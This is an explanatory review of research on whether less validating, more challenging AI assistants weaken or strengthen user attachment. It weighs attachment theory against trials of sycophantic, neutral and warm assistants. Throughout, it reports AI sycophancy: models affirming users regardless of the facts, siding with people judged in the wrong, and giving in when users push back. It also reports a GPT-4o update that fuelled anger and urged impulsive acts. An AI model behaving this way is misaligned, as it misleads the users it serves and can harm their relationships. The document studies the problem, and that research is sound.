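# Does a challenging, non-validating conversational style increase or reduce attachment to AI assistants?

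## What the question asks, and what counts as attachment

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Companies sell them mainly as help with work and study, but people also use them for personal matters. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports polling in which 27 percent of Americans had done so, for purposes including relationship advice, romance and companionship. These assistants are prone to sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views, actions or self-image whether or not the facts warrant it. Their developers are trying to reduce this through training.

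An assistant that disagrees honestly and approves only sometimes might weaken users' attachment, or it might strengthen it for some of them. Less flattery may mean less affection, since people do drift away from those who criticise them. But people also keep friends who argue with them, and many can still recall a word of praise from a teacher who rarely gave any.

### One quarrel, four replies

Suppose a user writes to an assistant about her sister, who came forty minutes late to their father's birthday dinner. The user felt hurt. She took the lateness as proof that her sister has never respected her, shouted at her in front of the family, and left.

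An affirming assistant replies that this sounds awful, that the sister plainly has no respect for her, and that she was right to leave. A neutral one says that people run late out of disregard or because of traffic, and that some people would have left while others would have stayed and talked about it the next day. A warmly challenging assistant says that of course it hurt, after all the work she had put into the evening, but that one late arrival is weak evidence of lifelong contempt and that the shouting may have spoiled her father's birthday. A coldly challenging assistant makes the same two objections without acknowledging the hurt.

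| Reply | Validates the hurt | Agrees about the sister | Approves of shouting and leaving | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral | no | takes no side | takes no side | barely |
| Warmly challenging | yes | no | no | yes |
| Coldly challenging | no | no | no | no |

Validation means telling a person that their feelings or views make sense. An assistant can validate the hurt without taking a position on the sister's motives or agreeing that shouting was a good idea. Warmth is a friendly manner that expresses care, and it can vary independently of agreement. A neutral style presents several perspectives without affirming or opposing the user's view, while a challenging style questions that view and offers counterarguments. Psychotherapists use an older term, confrontation, for directly opposing a client's account or behaviour. It covers everything from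 supportive disagreement to hostile attack, so a finding about "confrontation" could apply to either of the last two rows.

Those two rows differ in two columns at once, but the two can vary separately. An assistant could coldly remark that anger is a normal response to a forty-minute wait, or kindly suggest that there wasn't much to be upset about. When a developer replaces an affirming assistant with a cooler, more argumentative one, four things change together. If users then leave or cling to it, nobody can tell which of the four was responsible.

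People who read such conversations can tell some of these qualities apart. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had volunteers rate chats in which a bot had been told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The ratings fell into three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. On a five-point scale, the flattering bot averaged 4.46 for uncritical agreement and the challenging bot 2.70. The gap for excitement was far smaller, 3.93 against 3.51, so a bot can challenge someone and still seem excited to talk to them. However, volunteers who saw more uncritical agreement also tended to see more empathy, with a correlation of 0.34 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The volunteers were rating other people's conversations, and their ratings may be a poor guide to how users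 come to feel about a bot.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues summarise an earlier scheme by Cheng and colleagues that defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its five behaviours include emotional validation and endorsing whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents. A developer who trained against that measure would discourage both "of course it hurt" and the verdict on the sister. "Less sycophantic" can therefore describe either of the two challenging assistants, which may well affect attachment differently.

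### Attachment and its neighbours

Attachment is an emotional bond. Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and the adults who care for them, and later included bonds between adults. *AI in Psychotherapy* restates the definition that John Bowlby, the theory's founder, gave in 1969. Under this definition, a person seeks to be near the attachment figure, turns to the figure when upset (safe haven), gains enough confidence from the figure to go off and do things elsewhere (secure base), and feels sad or upset when contact ends or is about to end (separation distress).

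For the woman in the example, seeking closeness would mean opening the app with no task in mind, and using the assistant as a safe haven would mean going to it straight after the dinner. The assistant would be a secure base if talking to it gave her the nerve to ring her sister. This criterion is easier to overlook, but it's the only one about what she does outside the relationship, and a bond that meets the other three without it looks much less healthy.

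Dependence differs from attachment. A dependent person feels a need for one source of support, finds other sources inadequate, and functions worse without it. A retired man might talk to the same assistant every evening and grieve if the company withdrew it, but still phone his brother when things go badly and get on with his week during an outage. He is attached but not dependent. Patients in psychotherapy can also have a strong bond with a therapist without depending on them. A junior manager, meanwhile, can be dependent with no bond. She can't send an email until the assistant has approved it, her colleagues' opinions don't settle her, and her work stalls when the site is down, yet she would switch to a rival product tomorrow without regret. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes research by a team there, who argue that addictive chatbot use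 is real and find three patterns of it. One of these, information-seeking with no emotional tie, resembles her case.

Reliance means using an assistant's advice or help. An accountant who checks tax rules with an assistant because it keeps getting them right is sensibly relying on it, without feeling any attachment. Trust is the expectation that what the assistant says will prove correct. It can exist without reliance, as when a patient believes an assistant's account of a drug but asks the pharmacist anyway. Someone can also be attached without much trust, like a companion app user who is fond of the app but checks every fact it gives. Theorists have usually held that trust develops before attachment. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues that this order may be reversed with conversational AI, because users can bond with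 a system by talking to it before they judge whether it is reliable. If so, a reputation for honesty might matter less early on than the strengthening argument below requires.

Time spent with an assistant is easy to record but a poor measure of attachment. A programmer may have an assistant open for eight hours and never think of it after work, while a widow who talks to hers for ten minutes before bed might miss it deeply if it were gone. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise says that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing one's emotions.

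A better test is whether the person would accept a technically comparable assistant as a replacement. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* observes that such an assistant may not feel like the same companion. The accountant and the junior manager would accept the replacement, but the retired man wouldn't, or at least not at first.

Existing questionnaires often fail to separate attachment, dependence and addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that some scales of "AI dependence" include symptoms of behavioural addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and so may mix emotional with functional dependence. Others measure strong attachment and include no indicator of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* cites work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment plus difficulty stopping, a definition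 that can't be used to test whether attachment leads to addiction. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies across this area by the strength of their evidence and put sixteen in the lower grade, six in the middle one and none higher.

Better instruments now exist, including Kasturiratna and Hartanto's 15-item AI Attachment Scale. According to Research@SMU (2026), they tested it on 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, and built it partly to help researchers distinguish attachment from dependency, liking, trust and general use. Its three parts measure emotional closeness, social substitution (talking to the AI instead of people) and normative regard (respect or moral consideration for the AI). Social substitution is closer to dependence than to Bowlby's criteria, so a study that reported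 only the total score could show "attachment" rising when the only change was that users saw less of their friends.

### Are bonds with chatbots attachment at all?

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School finds all four criteria for attachment among users of AI companions, apps such as Replika that companies build for lasting emotional relationships. He calls the apps "hyper attachment" objects because they draw out especially strong attachment behaviour. He attributes this to the way they respond, seem to empathise, validate, don't judge, and are always there, a combination that other attachment figures rarely offer.

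De Freitas has much better evidence for some criteria than for others. On closeness, Replika users rated their companion above every human relationship except one with a family member. On separation, researchers asked Replika users to compare losing the companion with losing other favourite things. The users expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, and more than anything else they were asked about except a pet, but they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. This contrast is the most persuasive part of his case, because we would expect disappointment from customers who had merely lost a good product. On comfort, talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a time about as well as talking to a human stranger, though in another study a randomly chosen human texting partner helped more. De Freitas has little evidence for the secure base, which he calls the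 most tentative of his four claims. In one six-week study, students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one, and some teenagers use companions to practise social situations.

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues are more sceptical in a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they separated physical robots from software and assessed 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025 against strict definitions. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Heavy use or a habit of seeking reassurance did not meet their definition of addiction,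 which required that the person lose control over the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from it. That finding is relevant to the safe haven criterion for attachment but leaves the other three open.

The review has its own weaknesses. The team's original search logs were lost, and its set of studies is not exhaustive. De Freitas's mourning research did not appear in a journal until 2026, so the two sides may be relying partly on different evidence. But the disagreement seems to come mostly from different standards. De Freitas looks for evidence of each criterion somewhere among companion users, while the reviewers require a single stable bond that meets all four. Studies that each find one criterion in different people would therefore satisfy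 De Freitas but not the reviewers.

Others would change the definition. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way, but reports that some scholars want to keep the classic interpersonal criteria. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, draw on research on close relationships and accept that interactions with chatbots have some of the usual features, such as mutual influence and frequent, varied conversation over time.

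It is less clear how much of this applies to general assistants. The same line of research that put Replika above most friends found that ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Yet Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point to growing use of general-purpose models for social and emotional conversation, so the weaker bond may be the more common one. When studying the effect of style, it is safest to measure the four criteria separately, without deciding whether the bond counts as attachment. An assistant that argues might easily become less of a safe haven but more of a secure base, and averaging the criteria into a single attachment score would hide both changes.

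### The rival predictions

If less validation weakens attachment, people with a less validating assistant should, after some weeks, seek it out less, turn to it less for comfort and mind less about losing it than people with a more validating one. The two assistants must otherwise be the same, including in warmth, accuracy and availability. De Freitas's account suggests the same result, because he thinks validation is one of the features that make people so attached to AI companions.

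The strengthening prediction is that selective validation increases attachment. If an assistant disagrees when it has grounds to and approves when the user has given it reason to, users will seek more closeness and comfort from it, and feel more distress at separation, than they would with an assistant that approves of everything.

These two predictions are partly compatible, because one concerns the amount of validation and the other its pattern. An assistant that never validates its users could lose them, while one that validates selectively could keep them more attached than one that always validates. The predictions conflict only on whether constant or selective validation produces more attachment, and an experiment that compares constant validation with none would not test that.

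Selective validation could strengthen a bond in several ways. Contingent validation depends on what the person said or did, so it is informative and the person can learn what earns it. Intermittent validation is the broader term for validation given on some occasions and not others, and it may follow no rule that the user can find. Unpredictable rewards may also increase wanting without increasing liking, so that a person feels more driven to seek an experience but enjoys it no more. Psychotherapy suggests another way, through the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. In rupture and repair, the alliance is strained or breaks down, and then client and therapist work to restore it. A disagreement that ends well may therefore strengthen a bond more than never having disagreed.

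Style might also change the kind of attachment while leaving its strength roughly the same. In attachment theory, reliable support produces secure attachment, while people whose attachment figures respond inconsistently may become anxious about the relationship and seek reassurance and closeness more intensely. De Freitas thinks abrupt app updates could have this effect. An assistant that sometimes withholds approval won't necessarily make users anxious, because the inconsistency that worries attachment theorists is in the response to distress, such as comforting a user on Monday and brushing her off on Tuesday. The warmly challenging assistant is consistent by this standard, since it acknowledges her hurt every time and disagrees only about the sister.

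The effect may also vary between users. Dolan describes a study in which users who worry more about rejection in human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use. If challenge makes some users less attached and anxious users more attached, the average effect could be near zero even though both groups changed a lot.

### What developers are betting on

OpenAI has treated sycophancy and emotional reliance as related problems. In April 2025 it released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and lists emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) had introduced a version of its public rules for model behaviour in which the default style was warm and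 empathetic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. These documents don't cover what a developer should do if honest disagreement turns out to make some users more attached. It is also not obvious that developers should aim for less attachment. De Freitas, in an interview with Boles, called attachment to an AI "not problematic per se" and saw the danger in how a company's decisions can then harm the user.

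When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users reportedly found it colder and less sycophantic than the previous model. De Freitas and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the release, and found that the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20 to 33 percent. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had turned into someone else. This is decent evidence that people had bonded with the old style. It doesn't show how attached they would have become to the new style, because everyone who encountered it had just lost a warmer assistant. People who post on Reddit are also unusual, and probably use ChatGPT more than most of its users do.

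Random assignment avoids the problem. Chance decides which person gets which assistant, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the assistants. One three-week trial has compared assistant styles this way. Researchers often report the size of such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within a group. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, the flattering bot averaged 4.09 for overall sycophancy and the challenging bot 2.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.60, so d was 2.32, which is very large. For excitement alone, d was 0.46. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 means that about 68 percent of the higher group scored above the lower group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

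## Affirmation and the feeling of being understood

The main reason to expect less attachment to a less validating assistant is that affirmation makes people feel understood. That feeling is pleasant and fairly rare, so a user who gets it from an assistant keeps going back. Her friends and relatives, who get tired, have troubles of their own and sometimes take the other side, start to look worse by comparison. If attachment grows this way, training the assistant not to affirm users would remove its cause.

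The link between affirmation and feeling understood is doubtful, because people can feel understood by someone who disagrees with them. Suppose a woman shouts at her sister for coming late to their father's birthday dinner. A friend who knows how long she has waited for her sister to put the family first may leave her feeling better understood than a stranger who takes her side at once, even if the friend thinks she was wrong to shout. The effect of cutting affirmation therefore depends on how much of the feeling of being understood comes from agreement.

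### Responsiveness between people

Psychologists who study couples and friends call the feeling of being understood "perceived partner responsiveness". According to *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023), one person discloses something, the other responds, and the first judges whether the response showed that the other understood her thoughts and needs, validated her position and cared about her well-being. The feeling depends entirely on her judgment, so a husband who understands her perfectly but shows it badly won't produce it, and a program that may understand nothing still can.

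Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, proposed responsiveness as a theme that could unify the study of relationships. Researchers have since linked it to satisfaction, intimacy and secure attachment, according to *Spanish Adaptation of the Perceived Responsiveness and Insensitivity Scale* (2025). In diary studies, people rated each conversation and reported more intimacy after those in which they had disclosed more, partly because the other person had seemed responsive. Disclosing feelings predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts did. However, diary studies can't show whether intimacy or perceived responsiveness comes first, since people who already feel close to someone may rate that person as more responsive.

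If the same process works with software, users will feel less validated by an assistant that stops agreeing with them, but they could still feel understood and cared for. The theory therefore predicts that less affirmation will reduce attachment, but not necessarily by much.

### What an affirming assistant supplies

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) applied this research to AI assistants in five preregistered studies, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting the data. The studies involved 3,075 American adults and used up to three styles of assistant, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format.

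For the sycophantic assistant, the researchers wrote a prompt that told the model to agree with users and support their views. Language models tend to affirm users even when nobody asks them to, so for the neutral assistant, the researchers let the model draft a reply with no instruction about stance, then used a second model call to remove any validating or affirming language. For the challenging assistant, they used the neutral prompt and added a hidden earlier exchange in which the user appeared to ask the assistant to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

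These recipes don't neatly match the four replies about the late sister. The filter on the neutral assistant would probably have removed "of course it hurt" along with any approval of the shouting, so a difference between the sycophantic and neutral assistants could come from validating feelings, agreeing with views, or both. The article describes no such filter for the challenging assistant, which may have kept some of the model's usual sympathy.

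In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Understanding and care mattered much more to them from the person than from the AI (d = 0.77), as did validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). The difference was smaller for confidence about what to do next (d = 0.29) and negligible for practical advice.

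Another 391 people talked through a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher on understanding and care (0.54) and on validation and recognition (0.73), but about the same on practical advice (0.07). So affirmation gave people more of what they would normally look for in a friend.

In the third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult, talked to one of the same two assistants, and then imagined raising the matter with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.27). Both effects were a little stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. The second result's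 meaning for attachment is unclear, because people who feel they have talked enough may not call a friend but also have less reason to return to the assistant.

### Three weeks with one style

In the fourth study, the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group with no assistant. The sample matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. People with an assistant had four conversations a week with it, twelve in total, each at least seven turns long and on a personal topic they picked from a list of sixteen.

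Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.33). The researchers calculated d from the spread of participants' averages across the weeks. Averages vary less than single answers, so this d is larger than one based on single answers would be. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks to me more like a quick judgment of the assistant than a bond deepening from week to week.

 

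After every conversation the participants also rated the assistant and their own state of mind.

| Outcome | Sycophantic against neutral | Sycophantic against challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant | higher | higher |
| Finding the conversation helpful | higher | higher |
| Mood after the conversation | better | better |
| Intention to act on the advice | stronger | stronger |
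| Certainty in one's own view | no significant difference | higher |

The article doesn't directly compare the challenging assistant with the neutral one, because every corrected comparison includes the sycophantic assistant. A direct comparison would show whether opposing users has worse effects than merely not affirming them. The certainty ratings don't establish that challenge made people less sure than neutrality did, since one difference can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it when the two are almost the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could run the missing comparison.

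Feeling understood was the only one of these ratings that rose over the three weeks. It started higher and rose faster in the sycophantic group. It also rose in the neutral group, even though the assistants kept no memory between conversations and a filter had removed the neutral assistant's affirming language. Perhaps people got better at explaining themselves. Affirmation helps people feel understood but isn't necessary for it.

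The researchers also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the preference for the assistant each of these feelings explained. Feeling understood accounted for 0.22 points, or 59 percent, of the 0.37-point difference. Finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48 percent and good mood for 34 percent, while greater certainty did not explain the difference. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the feelings overlap, and someone who enjoys a conversation will tend to rate it well on all of them. The study randomly assigned the conversational style but not how understood people felt, so some participants may have liked the assistant for other reasons and then reported that it understood them.

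Some evidence supports the last part of the argument, that other people seem worse by comparison. Participants with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.26). They spent about as much time with others and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But while the neutral group felt more understood by people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, the difference in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. This smaller gap accounted for 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction.

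Sycophantic assistants might instead have made participants resent the people they complained about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an extra experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. The comparison account is therefore the better explanation, though resentment could still build up over twelve conversations.

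An assistant can shift people's preferences in this direction without special instructions. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day. Among participants assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Neither preference changed much among participants assigned non-personal topics. This fits the research on responsiveness, in which closeness begins when someone discloses something.

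Shi and colleagues think that a good experience raises people's opinion of what AI can offer emotionally, so they choose it again and come to see human support as more trouble. Everyone in the study used GPT-4o, which tends to affirm people by default but is also available at any hour and never distracted. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the shift would remain if the model affirmed people less.

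### How close this comes to attachment

Wanting advice from an assistant is closest to the safe haven criterion, but people can rely on an assistant for advice without feeling a bond with it. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report whether participants minded losing their assistant after three weeks, so the trial provides no evidence about separation distress.

The study also provides little evidence about seeking closeness, because participants were paid to come back. They earned a $10 bonus for completing all twelve conversations, and 84.3 percent of those with an assistant did so, with no significant difference between styles. We don't know how many people would have kept using the challenging assistant without the bonus.

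The topics also made a large difference between styles more likely. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. This was sensible for studying the harm flattery does, but in ordinary use an honest assistant would often tell users they were right. The trial's challenging assistant had instructions to look for flaws, so participants could not get its approval even by making a good decision.

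The trial doesn't test the prediction that selective validation strengthens attachment, because each assistant kept to one style throughout. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant, but this shows only that the amount of validation affects that feeling.

The lack of memory may have handicapped the challenging assistant in particular. An assistant can say "you were right to leave" without knowing anything about the person, but useful disagreement often depends on her history. If it remembered her earlier quarrels with her sister, it could point out that she regretted shouting the last time. But memory could also make an assistant less likely to disagree, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation makes models more sycophantic.

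In the trial, the sycophantic assistant's effect on the main outcomes did not vary significantly with the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their earlier trust in AI advice. This counts against the idea that affirmation only draws in the isolated. It doesn't rule out a different effect on people who worry a lot about rejection, because none of these traits is the same as that worry.

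### "Dependence" after one conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about how affirmation affects users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Even when the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

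The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. People who received affirming replies were more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the assistant 6 to 9 percent more, depending on the measure, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again.

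"Dependence" is too strong a word for those last results. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured return with one question about how likely participants would be to use the model "for similar questions in the future". Participants answered it at the end of a survey that lasted 12 minutes in one experiment and 20 in another. Nobody could show dependence in that time, and someone who merely relied on the assistant would also give a high answer. The preprint's caption for these results had the better wording, that sycophancy "fosters reliance", which the *Science* version changed to "fosters dependence".

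The 13 percent is the gap between an assistant that always approves and one that always condemns. Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. They had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from people liking approval and how much from their disliking condemnation.

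The gap is surprisingly small given how harsh the second assistant was. In the live conversations, it was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. If that is a 13 percent increase, people whose assistant had spent eight rounds telling them they were in the wrong still rated their likelihood of returning at roughly 4.7 on average, above the midpoint of 4. They may have been polite or thought the criticism was fair, but one conversation with a condemning assistant didn't stop most of them from wanting to return.

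One of the experiments also tested whether people prefer affirmation from a machine. Cheng and colleagues showed everyone replies written by AI but told some participants that a person had written them. Affirmation raised the likelihood of returning by 0.96 points, and believing that a human had written the reply raised it by a further 0.67. Seemingly human advice therefore had a clear advantage when the words were the same. Friends and family can lose that advantage, though, because people usually affirm one another less often than these models do.

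Another experiment varied whether the assistant replied in a warm, human-like style or a machine-like one. Affirmation raised people's belief in the assistant's integrity, but less so when the reply was warm. This difference was only just statistically significant. If it is real, a warm assistant would lose less trust by withholding affirmation than a machine-like one would.

Users don't always recognise when an assistant is affirming them. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' research rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic assistants as equally objective. One likely reason is that the sycophantic assistant rarely told users outright that they were right, and expressed its approval in neutral, academic language. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes other experiments in which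 participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People may therefore not recognise an assistant's honesty, at least when they first use it.

### Users who choose affirmation or push for it

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which assistant people got, but ordinary users can switch products, change the settings or argue until they get the answer they want. To study switching between products, Ibrahim and colleagues, in their fifth study, asked 500 people to talk briefly with each of the three assistants, unlabeled and in random order, and then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent of people, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

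People who chose the affirming assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective, so users can notice the difference when they have several styles to compare. An assistant that didn't set out to affirm them was the choice of 45.4 percent of people. They had only three turns with each assistant, which is enough for a first impression, and we don't know whether either group would have kept its preference after a month.

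Users can also push an assistant towards affirmation mid-conversation. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Shen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Users also pushed back most often when discussing relationships, in 21 percent of conversations against an average of 15 percent elsewhere. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail.

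Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of the conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. Claude probably does agree more with users who push back, but some of the difference may come from how sycophancy was measured. The grader's criteria included whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that test if a user challenges it. The grader was also a Claude model, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its judgments by hand.

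An assistant that objects at first but gives in when users persist validates them only some of the time, and teaches them that persistence earns approval. A developer could accidentally produce this pattern by training an assistant to disagree more, but not to maintain its position when users object. This would be a poor imitation of honest disagreement, and might affect attachment quite differently.

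User choice also makes it risky to compare attachment among the existing users of two products. Suppose half of an affirming assistant's users score 7 out of 10 for attachment and half score 3, for an average of 5. The company makes the assistant more challenging, and everyone's attachment falls by one point. The less attached half, now at 2, then leave. The remaining users average 6, so a survey of them would seem to show that challenge increased attachment, even though it reduced everyone's. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to follow the people who leave as well as those who stay.

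Anthropic used the patterns it found to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, though other changes between the models may have contributed.

In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Simple reassurance would have been more affirming, but this reply drew more on what the user had said and may have left them feeling better understood. Anthropic had only the transcripts, so it couldn't find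 out how users felt about such replies or whether they came back.

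## Warmth as a separate cause of attachment

An assistant that stops agreeing with people can still be friendly. It can make jokes, mention a bad day of its own, ask how last week's job interview went and sound pleased about the answer, all without telling a user that she was right to shout at her sister. If friendliness creates a bond by itself, users could stay almost as attached after developers remove sycophancy.

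The three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants couldn't test whether warmth separately causes attachment, because the researchers gave all three the same instructions on tone. A proper test has to vary the tone between assistants and run long enough for users to form a bond.

### A dial for warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two randomised trials of this kind in the United Kingdom, varying what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. An assistant high in this behaviour jokes, shows a personality, simulates emotions, claims experiences it can't have had, reveals more about itself over time and acts as though it has a stake in the user's life. "Warm" is a convenient name for such an assistant and "cold" for its opposite, but the behaviour goes well beyond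 a friendly and caring manner, which doesn't require talking about oneself.

The obvious way to make an assistant warm is to ask for it in the prompt, but users can talk an assistant out of a prompted personality. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations while the model is running, which pushes the model towards a certain kind of reply without changing its instructions or anything the user typed. If h is the list of activations and v is the steering vector, the model carries on its calculation with

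h + λv

in place of h. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 1 the researchers add the whole vector, at λ = 0.5 they add half of it, and at λ = −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold. At λ = 0 the model behaves as it normally would.

To find a suitable v, the team had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one to the same message. Training then adjusted v to increase this quantity:

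log [p(warm reply with v) / p(warm reply without v)] − log [p(cold reply with v) / p(cold reply without v)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to a reply. The quantity is large when adding v makes warm replies more likely and cold ones less likely. Training also lowered the quantity for −v, so that subtracting v would favour cold replies.

In tests, simulated users asked partway through a conversation for a different manner, such as talking like close friends. Models with prompted personalities shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the model steered with the vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people saw the assistant as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and no less coherent.

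The trials used five levels of warmth (λ) between −1 and 1. For comparison, the team scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the steered model at λ = 0.28, so a typical assistant is already on the warm side of this scale.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold assistant

In the main trial, a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a steered version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined how warm each person's assistant was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether they discussed emotional and personal topics or debated British policy. Participants rated the assistant after each conversation and answered questions about attachment once a week. For separation distress, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished.

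The table gives the average difference between the warm assistants (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0), in points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant | +10.34 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.40 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Liking it | +5.44 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |

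Warmth therefore made people sadder about the conversations ending, although they found the warm assistants no more useful. We would expect this from a bond rather than from satisfaction with a good product. However, the effect was modest, at six points, and the trial did not measure whether people used the assistant as a secure base.

"Reliance" here combines wanting to discuss problems with the assistant between sessions and acting on what it said. The topic of conversation affected reliance much more than warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.61 points higher than those who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month.

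Attachment peaked with moderately warm assistants and was lower with the warmest. A typical 2025 model, at λ = 0.28, is closer to that peak than to either extreme. Making such a model warmer might increase attachment only a little, while making it much colder would probably reduce it.

In the first session, people found the warm assistants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth this advantage had shrunk by 62 percent, to about 4 points. Engagement scores fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm assistants and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cold assistant. First impressions of a cooler model may therefore exaggerate how much people will dislike it later.

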